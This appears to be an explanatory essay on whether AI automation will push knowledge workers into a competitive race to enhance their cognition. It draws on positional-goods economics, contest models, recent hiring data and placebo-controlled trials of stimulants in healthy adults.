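# Competitive pressure on knowledge workers to enhance their cognition as AI automates their work

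## What cognitive enhancement is and why workers might compete over it

Cognitive enhancement means using a drug, device or biological intervention to improve attention, memory, reasoning or wakefulness in someone who is not being treated for an illness. Coffee before a night shift counts, and so would a brain implant in a healthy accountant. Bioethicists have argued about the practice for decades, mostly about its use by students and soldiers, but the spread of artificial intelligence through office work adds a question about jobs. If AI does more of the knowledge work, will people enhance themselves to keep the work that is left, even when they would rather not?

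The main kinds of enhancement differ a great deal in how they work and in who can get them.

- Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy, while nicotine acts on receptors involved in attention; adults in most countries can buy both in any corner shop.
- Prescription stimulants such as amphetamine (Adderall) and methylphenidate (Ritalin) raise the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, which helps some people to concentrate; doctors prescribe them for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, a related wakefulness drug, for narcolepsy, so everyone else needs an obliging doctor or an illegal seller.
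- Brain stimulation devices send a weak electric current or a magnetic pulse through the skull to make parts of the brain more or less excitable, and hobbyists can buy or build the electrical kind.
- Implants put electrodes in or on the brain so that it can exchange signals with a computer; surgeons fit them in patients with conditions such as paralysis, not in healthy workers.
- Embryo selection lets parents who use in vitro fertilization choose among their embryos by a genetic score that weakly predicts intelligence, a service that a few companies now sell.

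Embryo selection fits the definition awkwardly because parents are choosing which child to have, not improving anyone's mind. Their choice also could not affect who gets a job for about twenty years. *Cognitive Enhancement*, an overview of methods and ethics, uses a wider definition that includes external information systems, so an AI assistant would count as an enhancement too. The narrower definition is more useful here because the worry is about what people do to their bodies.

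### Why an edge can be worth paying for

The reason to expect a race comes from the economics of "positional goods", a term the British economist Fred Hirsch coined in his 1976 book on the social limits to growth. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), an article about Hirsch, illustrates the idea with a man at the circus who stands on tiptoe for a better view. Soon the rest of the crowd does the same. Nobody sees better than before and everybody's feet hurt, but anyone who stands normally again sees less than at the start.

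Hirsch never defined positional goods precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concluded from his book that he meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly so, such as Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. If three attractive jobs are open, the three applicants with the best qualifications get them, however good the others are. If every applicant first studies for another year, the same three people probably get the jobs, a year later and at greater expense. Hirsch described this as a lengthening obstacle course, and the waste was one of his main complaints.

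The American economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods that people value mainly by comparison with what others have. His 2005 paper, *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, describes a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of vacation where others get six and two weeks where others get one, most choose the four weeks. Frank infers that people buy too much housing and too little leisure, much as rival states buy too many weapons. Enhancement would follow the same pattern if workers gave up sleep and health, which are valuable regardless of what others have, for an advantage that disappears once their competitors enhance too.

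In a contest for a fixed number of jobs, that edge is a positional good, meaning that its value to a worker depends on having more of it than others do. The contest becomes an enhancement race when each person gains by enhancing their cognition, regardless of what the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had done so.

Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, argues that good jobs are positional, or fixed in number, only at the very top, as with the 500 chief executives of the Fortune 500, and in a few professions with high barriers to entry, such as medicine. Elsewhere, Lee argues, companies can add positions, and employers in many skilled fields were constantly looking for more people. This is a good objection to Hirsch in ordinary times, but it is weaker if AI reduces the number of people employers want, because better applicants would then be competing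 for fewer places. We need a separate model to work out how automation changes the reward for being slightly better.

Enhancement may also create value besides changing who wins. Greely and colleagues (2008), in *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, contrast two cases. In an exam that only a set percentage can pass, one student's pill takes a place from another student. A very safe drug that let surgeons save more patients would leave the world better off even if every surgeon took it. They add that it matters whether a drug improves learning or only raises a score on the day of the exam. In most office work, enhancement would both create value and add to the competition. An analyst who stays alert and catches an error helps the client, but she also raises the standard her colleagues have to meet. Competition over enhancement therefore does net harm only if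 its harms outweigh the value of the extra work it produces.

### Direct and indirect coercion

Direct coercion occurs when an employer or authority requires enhancement or penalizes refusal. Indirect coercion occurs when people who decline enhancement fall behind those who accept it, even though nobody requires it.

Farah, Illes and colleagues (2004), in *Neurocognitive Enhancement*, made an early distinction between direct coercion and the indirect pressure to keep up with enhanced colleagues. They cited legal precedents on direct coercion, such as a Connecticut statute on school staff who recommend psychiatric drugs for pupils, but found it hard to name any legal framework that protects people from the indirect pressure. They also doubted that people would want one, since a ban would itself be coercive, denying some people a safe means of self-improvement to spare others the consequences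 of declining it. Greely and his co-authors favored prohibiting direct coercion, except in particular occupations where it substantially improves safety, and discouraging indirect coercion.

Outside the armed forces, direct coercion looks like the lesser worry. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu, 2014) observes that no employer requires caffeine, although it is a cognitive enhancer. Caffeine is cheap, legal and familiar, so employers inclined to require enhancement would probably start with it. Many offices provide free coffee without requiring staff to drink it.

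Indirect pressure is harder to rule out because it can work through belief alone. Maslen and colleagues point out that a worker who thinks her coworkers take a drug to be more productive may conclude that she has to take it too. This can happen even if her coworkers take nothing and the drug doesn't work. Maslen and colleagues say that whether such pressure raises use is a question for social science. It is a separate moral question whether the pressure is strong enough to be called "coercion".

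### Where treatment ends

The definition of enhancement excludes people being treated for an illness, but this boundary is hard to draw. Maslen and colleagues list several competing ways to draw it. The broadest counts any improvement on a person's earlier functioning that raises their chances of a good life. Others count only improvement beyond a normal level, or only improvement that does not correct a specific pathology.

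Adult ADHD best shows the difficulty of separating treatment from enhancement, since it is the main condition for which doctors prescribe amphetamine and methylphenidate. The ability to concentrate varies along a continuum, and a diagnosis sets a cut-off on it. The American Psychiatric Association moved the cut-off in 2013, in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual. People aged 17 and over now need five symptoms in one of two groups instead of six, and several symptoms must have appeared by age 12 instead of age 7 (Cuomo, Pinzi and Fagiolini, 2026, *Childhood ADHD and Its Adult Mimics*). When researchers applied both sets of criteria to the same sample of young adults, prevalence was 2.8% under the old criteria and about a quarter higher, at 3.55%, under the new ones. Some people who took Adderall as an enhancement in 2012 could therefore have taken it as a treatment in 2014 without any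 change in their symptoms.

The requirement that the condition began in childhood matters more. *The misuse of prescription stimulants* (Todorić Laidlaw, Caratan and Štracak, 2025) cites worldwide estimates that 2.58% of adults have the condition with that requirement and 6.76% without it. Adults often remember their childhood symptoms poorly, so a diagnosis can depend heavily on how thoroughly the clinician checks.

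ADHD diagnoses have risen quickly. About 6% of American adults reported a current diagnosis in 2023, according to Cuomo and colleagues, and about half of those had received it as adults. Bradlow, Armstrong and Ogden (2025) report in *Adult attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in Australia* that the number of people in Australia with prescriptions for ADHD medication grew by about 300% in ten years, to about 470,000 in 2022–2023. Clinicians missed many real cases in the past, particularly among women, and Cuomo and colleagues stress that nobody has measured how much of the rise comes from better detection and how much from looser diagnosis. These figures therefore don't show that workers are competing to enhance their cognition.

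Some prescribed use is probably enhancement, though. Greely and his co-authors describe a patient who admits to not meeting the criteria for ADHD but would like some Ritalin in reserve for important days at work. If the doctor agrees, surveys of non-medical use will not count this patient, because they cover only people who take a prescription drug without a prescription or in a way the prescriber did not intend. The surveys therefore miss an unknown amount of enhancement.

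Modafinil raises a similar problem involving employers. Doctors may prescribe it for shift work sleep disorder, a condition caused by unusual working hours. Maslen and colleagues note that calling this a treatment involves deciding to medicate the worker instead of changing the shifts.

### From bioethics to AI

Concern about competitive pressure to enhance predates concern about AI. In the United States, the President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003) had a section on coercion and social pressure, but placed it in a discussion of muscle enhancement. A staff paper on stimulants, written for the Council, was more relevant to office work. It said that these drugs also improve adults' performance and that their spread raises issues of competition. In 2004, Farah and colleagues regarded drugs as the only method already in use for enhancement. Brain–machine interfaces were still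 at the proof-of-concept stage.

In 2012, four British academies held a workshop on human enhancement and work. The summary of the Royal Society's *Human enhancement and the future of work* says that enhancements might affect even a person's ability to enter a profession, and that cost would be crucial to who provides them. The full report found little earlier debate about enhancement in the workplace. It warned that employers and staff might come to see enhancement as a solution to worsening conditions. It also recorded the sociologist Nikolas Rose's view that talk of an "arms race" was part of a culture of exaggerated claims about new technology. His caution still applies, because predictions of a race are much more common than measurements of one.

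Later arguments also considered automation. In *On the psycho-emotional deficitisation of workers in the age of cognitive enhancement*, Lindebaum and Langer (2022) argue that the most valuable products are now those that depend on human thought and cannot be automated, so workers have a reason to improve their own minds. They expect workers to feel deficient compared with technology and to turn to enhancement as a remedy, although they consider the evidence that it works weak to modest. The essay is theoretical and does not test whether workers behave this way.

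Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf (2026) make the most explicit case that workers may compete over cognitive enhancement. In *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace*, they discuss technology that monitors or alters brain activity on the job. They think employers may induce workers to use it, openly or covertly, and could make it a condition of employment. Even without pressure from employers, they argue, workers may feel compelled to enhance themselves to compete with enhanced co-workers, autonomous robots or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). They add that stimulation devices appear to fall outside the scope of the US Food and Drug Administration, so workers might face few obstacles to getting one.

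The evidence cited for the competitive part of the argument is thin. In one survey, more than 90% of Swiss college students were prepared to try new products that raise IQ. In another, approximately 20% of Japanese respondents were willing to use enhancement technologies. In a third, only 8% of researchers had tried brain stimulation on themselves for enhancement, although 39% thought it potentially useful for healthy people. None of these people was responding to a machine that threatened their job, and agreeing to try a hypothetical product requires no commitment. The reasoning also has a gap, because a small edge can decide a contest between two similar colleagues but may be worth nothing against a system that does the same task at a fraction of the price.

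### What to ask of each case

No one has yet observed a whole profession using cognitive enhancement to compete with AI, so the evidence has to come from settings where people already compete on mental or physical performance: universities, offices, cockpits, stadiums, chess tournaments and cram schools.

- Did the enhancement work, on the task that mattered and not only on a laboratory test?
- Did it spread through competition, or did people use it because they were tired, curious or fond of it?
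- What did it cost in health and money?
- Who paid: the user, the employer, the family or the public?
- What rules did anyone try, and did the rules reduce use or only hide it?

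## How automation changes the reward for enhancement

Suppose two analysts are competing for one promotion, worth 60 (in thousands of dollars) to whoever gets it. They are equally good, so each has an even chance. Either can take a drug whose price, side effects and legal risk together amount to a loss of 5. If only one takes it, that analyst wins 70% of the time. If both take it, the odds are even again. The table shows the first analyst's average payoff.

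| | Rival does not enhance | Rival enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **She does not enhance** | 30 | 18 |
| **She enhances** | 37 | 25 |

She averages 37 if only she takes the drug, for example, because 70% of 60 is 42 and the drug costs 5. Taking it leaves her 7 better off whatever her rival does. He is in the same position, so both take it and average 25, though they would average 30 if both abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to abstain would not help much, since either of them would gain 7 by breaking it. A fine would work if the employer could detect the drug often enough to make the expected fine more than 7.

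More generally, a worker gains by enhancing if:

(increase in her chance of winning × prize) + extra output she keeps > cost

In the example the drug produces no extra output, so the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12, against a cost of 5. Neither analyst would take the drug if the prize were below 25, or if the drug improved her chances by less than about 8 percentage points. The assumed 20 points is probably generous, because the measured effects of stimulants on healthy adults are small.

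Extra output can make the race worthwhile. If the drug makes each analyst's work worth 8 more and they keep all of it as bonuses, each ends up with 33, which is better than if neither had enhanced. If they keep only 2 of the 8 and the employer gets the rest, each ends up with 27 and is worse off than if neither had enhanced, even though the drug creates more value than it costs.

How much workers keep of the gains from enhancement depends on their bargaining power. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that workers lose bargaining power when AI replicates what they already do, and retain it when AI lets them do new things. He also predicts that people with talents AI cannot easily replace will gain disproportionately. If he is right on both points, automation would reduce what ordinary workers keep from enhancing and increase the reward for reaching the top.

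The game also assumes that both analysts can pay. If only one can, that analyst gets 37 and the other gets 18 every time they compete. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz speculate that if people could buy higher intelligence, the rich would become more productive and leave everyone else further behind. This seems more plausible for a brain implant than for a generic pill, which most professionals can afford.

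### More rivals and fewer places

Most contests have more than two entrants, and people choose whether to spend and how much. Economists often model this with a contest named after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. Each person's chance of winning is their own spending raised to the power *r*, divided by the sum of all entrants' spending, with each entrant's spending raised to the same power before adding. "Spending" here covers money, effort and damage to health.

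The exponent *r* measures how strongly spending affects the result. When *r* is 1, someone who spends twice as much as a single rival wins 67% of the time. When it is 0.5 she wins 59% of the time, and when it is 0 she wins 50% of the time regardless of what she spends.

Each contestant keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to their expected winnings. With *n* equally able contestants and a prize *V*, each spends:

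*rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

This holds as long as *r* is no more than *n*/(*n* − 1). Above that, contestants would lose money on average, and some would drop out. With *r* = 1 and a prize of 60, two contestants spend 15 each, or 30 in total, while ten spend 5.4 each, or 54 in total. More rivals therefore waste more of the prize overall, but each spends less, because a one-in-ten chance of winning isn't worth spending much on.

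Automation puts the most pressure on each worker when it removes some places but leaves most workers a decent chance of getting one. If ten workers have ten equally good places to fill, nobody needs to spend anything. If AI removes half of the places and the workers compete in pairs, each spends 15. If AI removes nine of the ten, each spends only 5.4. The prize for that single place would have to rise from 60 to about 167 before each worker spent 15 again.

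AI could increase the reward for enhancement, which is the difference between what the job pays and what the worker's next best option pays. If the job pays 100 and the next best option pays 40, the reward is 60. If AI reduces the next best option to 10, the reward rises to 90, and two workers competing for the job each spend 22.5 instead of 15. But AI might also reduce the job's pay, which would shrink the reward.

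### What has happened to hiring

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the best recent evidence on the number of jobs available in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used payroll records from the American company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% from November 2022 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

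Employers did this by hiring fewer young people, not by cutting base pay, and departures also fell. The losses were mostly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. In terms of the model, AI seems to be reducing the number of entry-level jobs in certain careers without yet changing their pay. If AI is increasing the reward for enhancement anywhere, students and new graduates are the most likely to notice.

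Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and there are good reasons for caution. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations saw a decline of about 18 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed fifth, but this halved to about 9 when the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduate jobs may have done badly for reasons other than AI, although education could also be the channel for AI's effect. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

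French data show a similar pattern. In the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, a press report on the study, puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. So in both countries it has become harder to get hired, but there is little sign so far that people who already have jobs are losing them.

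### The race between firms

The number of places could fall much further if firms are also racing each other to automate. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model identical firms that each choose what share of their tasks to automate. A firm keeps all the money it saves by replacing a worker. The worker then has less to spend, which reduces sales, but the firm shares that loss with its competitors and so mostly ignores it.

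One of their numerical examples has seven firms and AI that costs 30% of a worker's wage. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income. Automating a task then saves the firm 0.70 of a wage and reduces the industry's sales by 0.35 of a wage, of which the firm itself loses only 0.05. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, so firms stop short of full automation, at 65% of tasks, but automating 35% would maximize their combined profits. Workers and owners both end up worse off, like the two analysts.

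The model has one industry and one period. In its basic version, wages are fixed and owners spend none of their income on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and still find that firms automate too much, but this result depends on laid-off workers recovering less than their old income. If those workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The model describes a future danger, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs have not reached the scale at which the effect would be visible, which fits the payroll data.

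If the trap did occur, workers would face both fewer places and a worse fallback. The policies in the model would also affect enhancement, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't discuss this. A universal basic income goes to people whether or not they win a promotion, so it makes losing easier to bear but doesn't change the prize, which is the difference between winning and losing. Wage insurance for people who lose their jobs improves the fallback, so it should reduce the pressure to enhance. A tax on automation, the only measure that fully corrects the problem in their model, would preserve places.

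### Whether AI narrows the gaps between workers

AI also changes *r*, which is how much the result depends on what each worker puts in. If AI makes everyone's work similar regardless of ability, a small cognitive improvement makes less difference. In the two-person game, suppose AI reduces the drug's advantage from 70:30 to 54:46. The drug is then worth 2.4, less than its cost of 5, so competition no longer gives either player a reason to take it.

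But narrower gaps could also intensify the competition. When one contestant's spending counts for four times as much as the other's, and *r* is 1, each spends 9.6 on a prize of 60 in the Tullock model, because the stronger one has less need to spend and the weaker one has less chance of winning. If their spending counts equally, each spends 15. The effect on enhancement therefore depends on how AI closes the gap. If AI takes over the thinking that the drug would have improved, the reward for enhancement falls. If it brings weaker workers up to the level of stronger ones and some other ability then decides between them, the reward for enhancing that ability rises.

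Experiments on how AI affects skill gaps have had mixed results. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-produced course materials, attributes the differences to who has to exercise judgment. AI helped weaker workers most when it supplied expertise they lacked or did tasks it could do reliably. When users had to decide for themselves what to accept from the AI, either stronger workers gained or everyone did worse. In Kenya, for example, open-ended business advice from AI helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly.

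Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran one of the larger recent trials. They gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information, and asked for a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated. With an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller. Participants then answered further questions without AI, and the gap among those who had used the assistant was 0.200.

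A secondary result of the trial is more relevant to stimulants. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the task regardless of how much time and effort they put in. On the unaided questions afterwards, heavy users did substantially better only if they had worked hard at the task. Cruces and colleagues did not assign effort at random, so this is only a correlation. If the pattern holds in offices, a drug that helps people concentrate would do little to improve a report they write with an assistant, but more to help them learn from writing it.

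*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports another trial, in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill at getting good answers out of the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or even did worse. So AI can replace a gap based on grades and knowledge with one based on skill at using AI. It's unclear whether stimulants would help with this skill, because checking an AI's work takes the judgment to notice errors as well as sustained attention.

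AI has narrowed the gap more often than it has widened it. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten studies. Seven found that AI narrowed the gap (in copywriting, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving), and three found that it widened the gap (in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that some of the narrowing in simple writing tasks may come from people submitting the AI's output almost unchanged. An employer who notices this may stop paying a person to do the work.

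Benzell and Myers also show that one technology can first narrow the gap between stronger and weaker workers and then widen it. In a simple version of their model, a job consists of two tasks, and output is the square root of the product of the skill levels at the two tasks. Workers hand a task to AI when AI is better at it than they are. In the example below, a strong worker has a skill of 9 at both tasks and a weaker one has a skill of 4. The last column extends Benzell and Myers's formula to enhancement, and gives the extra output if the weaker worker raises both her skills by 5%.

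| AI's skill | Strong worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Gap | Weaker worker's gain from enhancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 9 at the first task | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 36 at the first task | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 36 at both tasks | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

When AI first takes over a task from the weaker worker, half of her enhancement is wasted because she no longer uses that skill. As AI gets much better at that task, her skill at the other one becomes more valuable, so the same enhancement is worth more than it was before AI. Once AI does both tasks better than she can, enhancement is worth nothing. The numbers are invented, but the pattern shows why experiments with one generation of AI are a poor guide to the next. The model also assumes that workers know when AI is better than they are, and the Kenyan entrepreneurs evidently did not.

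### Contests in which everyone uses AI

Many employers choose between candidates by setting them a task, and AI changes what employers can infer from the result. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) model this kind of selection as a contest in *Performance Manipulation*. Candidates divide their effort between creative and mechanistic work. Abler candidates get more out of creative work, while everyone gets the same out of mechanistic work, which AI makes more productive. The employer wants creative work but sees only overall performance.

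When AI is weak, more able candidates perform better in the contest, so the employer can identify them. When AI is strong enough, even the most able do better with mechanistic work, so all candidates perform equally well on average and the employer can no longer tell them apart. Competition also pushes less able candidates to do more mechanistic work than they would if no prize were at stake, which Qiu, Yu and Xu call performance manipulation.

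Enhancements that raise ability would be useless in the strong-AI contest, because ability no longer affects performance. But an enhancement that makes effort easier, such as a drug that lets a candidate work through the night, would still help, since more mechanistic work still improves the odds. If Qiu and colleagues are right about how hiring contests are changing, AI could reduce demand for enhancements that raise intelligence while sustaining demand for those that keep people awake.

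Their advice to employers might make matters worse by giving job candidates more reason to enhance, although it also gives employers better information about candidates. They recommend tasks that need more judgment, which restore the advantage of greater ability, and mention that Google is piloting interviews in which candidates fix faulty code with an AI assistant. They also recommend larger rewards for the top performers, which increase the stakes. In the two-person game, raising the prize from 60 to 100 increases the value of the drug's advantage from 12 to 20.

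The theory assumes that AI improves at routine tasks but not at creative work, which is doubtful. If AI also becomes better at formulating problems and exercising judgment, redesigning the test will help only for a while. Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 1,500 programs from 28 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle and found that expert coders did more creative work than others but about the same amount of mechanistic work. The competitions took place between 2010 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the data cover only weak AI and can't settle what happens when AI is strong.

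### When AI overtakes the worker

Suppose an employer is choosing between a worker and an AI system that currently do a task equally well for the same money. If the worker takes a drug that makes her 5% more productive and the AI improves by 30% a year, the AI catches up after log(1.05)/log(1.30) = 0.19 years, or a little over two months.

A better drug doesn't help much. The advantage from a 20% enhancement, far more than anyone should expect from a pill, would last about eight months. The rate at which AI improves matters more. If the AI's output grows by 10% a year, the advantage from a 5% enhancement lasts about six months, and if it doubles each year, less than a month. The rate of 30% is only an illustration, but it is not obviously too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's performance on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024, although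 a benchmark score is not the same as productivity.

Employers take time to adopt AI after it becomes able to do a job, which gives workers more time. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), a report from the French Treasury, describes firms' adoption of AI as still modest and gives this as one reason studies cannot yet determine its total effect on employment. A worker might keep her job for a year or two after AI could have done it. But she would keep it because of her employer's plans, budgets and legal worries, and being 5% more productive would probably do little to help her keep it longer.

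Fast progress in AI also affects which enhancements are worth considering. Someone who takes a pill can stop when it no longer helps. Brain surgery is harder to reverse, and embryo selection could produce a benefit at work only after about twenty years. The faster AI improves, the harder it is to justify accepting a lasting drawback for a temporary advantage, at least on career grounds.

When AI outperforms workers at a task, the reward for enhancement ends only where the employer can use the AI instead. Computers have long been stronger than people at chess, but players still compete with one another for prizes because the rules keep computers out. Some jobs may be similarly protected by law or by customers who want to deal with a person, and workers in those jobs would still compete with one another.

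### AI tools as a rival to drugs

For most office workers, the obvious way to get ahead of a colleague is now to use AI better. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, suggests that the workers most at risk may be those competing against people who have learned to use AI, rather than against AI itself. This is an argument rather than a finding, but the experiments make it credible. In the Argentine trial, the assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.834 for the more educated. Both effects are much larger than the average effect trials have found for prescription stimulants in rested, healthy adults.

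AI tools are also cheap and legal, and employers often pay for them. Suppose an AI subscription costs 1 and gives the same 70:30 advantage as the drug. Both analysts will buy it before they think about drugs, and they end up with 29 each, a much smaller loss than the drug would cause. They may not lose anything, since the tool also increases their output. But if that extra output lets the employer manage with fewer analysts, the next contest will be harder.

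Once both have the tool, the drug is worth taking only if it improves the odds by more than 8 percentage points, by the earlier calculation. If AI now does the long stretches of reading and drafting for which people used to take Adderall, the drug probably won't help that much. If the job becomes checking the output of several AI agents late into the evening, staying alert could matter more than before, and using the tool would make the drug more useful. Nobody appears to have measured which is happening, for example by asking whether workers take fewer stimulants after they adopt AI tools.

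## Laboratory trials of stimulants in healthy adults

In the two-analyst game, a drug that costs its user 5 is worth taking only if it raises her chance of promotion by more than about 8 percentage points. Placebo-controlled trials give some idea of whether real stimulants help that much. Most trials use short tests that are very different from office work, such as recalling a list of words or holding back a key press. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested three stimulants in healthy adults using a harder task, the knapsack problem, which is a standard puzzle in computer science.

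### The knapsack trial

Suppose a bag holds 10 kg and there are four things to put in it.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 kg | 24 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 kg | 23 | 4.6 |
| D | 4 kg | 10 | 2.5 |

The obvious method, packing the item worth most per kilogram and then the next best that fits, can miss a better combination. Here A goes in first and leaves no room for B or C, so the bag ends up with A and D, worth 40. B and C would fit together if A were left out, and they are worth 47. The number of combinations to check rises from 16 with four items to 4,096 with twelve. A manager choosing projects under a fixed budget faces the same kind of problem.

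Bowman and colleagues graded each puzzle by how many items a person must choose correctly before the obvious method will solve the rest. The example above scores 1, because once a person has packed B, the method adds C. The puzzles in the trial scored from 0 to 4.

The 40 volunteers were aged 18 to 35 and answered advertisements on campus. Each came in on four days, at least a week apart, and took a different capsule each time: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine (the main ingredient of Adderall), 200 mg of modafinil, or a placebo. This crossover design compares each person with themselves, so differences in skill between people matter less. The doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe, and neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which capsule was which. Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, the volunteers tried eight puzzles of 10 or 12 items, twice each,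 with up to four minutes per attempt.

Participants solved about half the puzzles, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on methylphenidate they spent 29 seconds longer on each attempt than on placebo, and moved items in or out of the bag about 6 more times. On dextroamphetamine the increases were 19 seconds and 7 moves. Modafinil's effects on both were smaller and could have been due to chance. People on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as people on placebo spent on the hardest.

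The extra moves were poor. On all three drugs, the average value gained per move fell by about as much as it would have if the puzzles had been 1.5 points harder. People's first full bags also had less in common with the best solution, which suggests they searched less systematically.

The final bags were also worth slightly less when people took the drugs, by an estimated 0.003, apparently as a fraction of the best possible value. The main drawback was that people worked longer for no benefit, which in an office could mean finishing fewer tasks in a day.

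An earlier experiment without drugs helps explain why more effort didn't improve results. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) found that people kept working on knapsack puzzles well after more effort had stopped helping. Those who found the best solution often found it quickly but did not seem to realize it was the best. A drug that makes people persist doesn't address either problem.

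#### Who gained and who lost

People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on each drug, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's results on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Pure luck on the placebo day would not explain this, since it would produce a correlation of about zero. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made everyone's choices more random, which hurt people who had a good method, while weaker participants benefited from spending more time.

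If this is right, strong candidates for a top job have the most to lose from taking a stimulant. But the individual results may be unreliable. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine are thought to act on the brain in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other.

Other evidence is divided on whether the effects of stimulants depend on starting ability. Maslen and colleagues cite findings that methylphenidate improved self-control on cognitive tests only in people who had scored lowest on placebo. *Cognitive Enhancement With Stimulants* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall that found no benefit for participants, whatever their starting ability, on memory, self-control, creativity or a standardized achievement test.

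The knapsack trial also tested only one dose of each drug, on young people who had never taken psychiatric medication. Regular users might learn to work better on the drugs. The researchers had no specific hypotheses in advance and chose whichever statistical models fitted best, so the details need replication before anyone relies on them. A four-minute puzzle can't show how much persistence helps in the tenth hour of a working day, when people might otherwise give up.

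### Average effects in rested people

Meta-analyses combine many trials and express the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of single doses in healthy, rested adults, mostly in their twenties. Asterisks in the table mark results that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

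| Function | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 (3 studies) |
| Inhibitory control (holding back a response) | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating what is held in memory | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
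| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | one study only |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 (2 studies) |

If one test score decides the promotion and the two analysts are typical of the people in these trials, an effect of 0.21 would raise the user's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. In the game, that increase is worth about 3.5, less than the drug's cost of 5. An effect of 0.43 would raise her chance to about 62%, which is worth about 7. Methylphenidate could therefore be worth taking for a contest that depends on recall, such as a closed-book exam, but probably not for one that draws on many abilities. The 70% chance assumed earlier would require an effect of about 0.74, well above any of the reliable results in the table. The same drug would raise the user's chance more if the two rivals were unusually well matched, because a smaller improvement would be enough to put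 her ahead.

Roberts and colleagues' evidence is too uncertain to support their conclusion that dextroamphetamine does not improve cognition and that researchers can probably stop considering it. Their overall estimate for dextroamphetamine is the same as for methylphenidate, but it comes from 10 studies instead of 24, and the results of those studies vary more, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to moderate. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015) pooled 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate with 1,409 participants, and found no significant difference between the two drugs.

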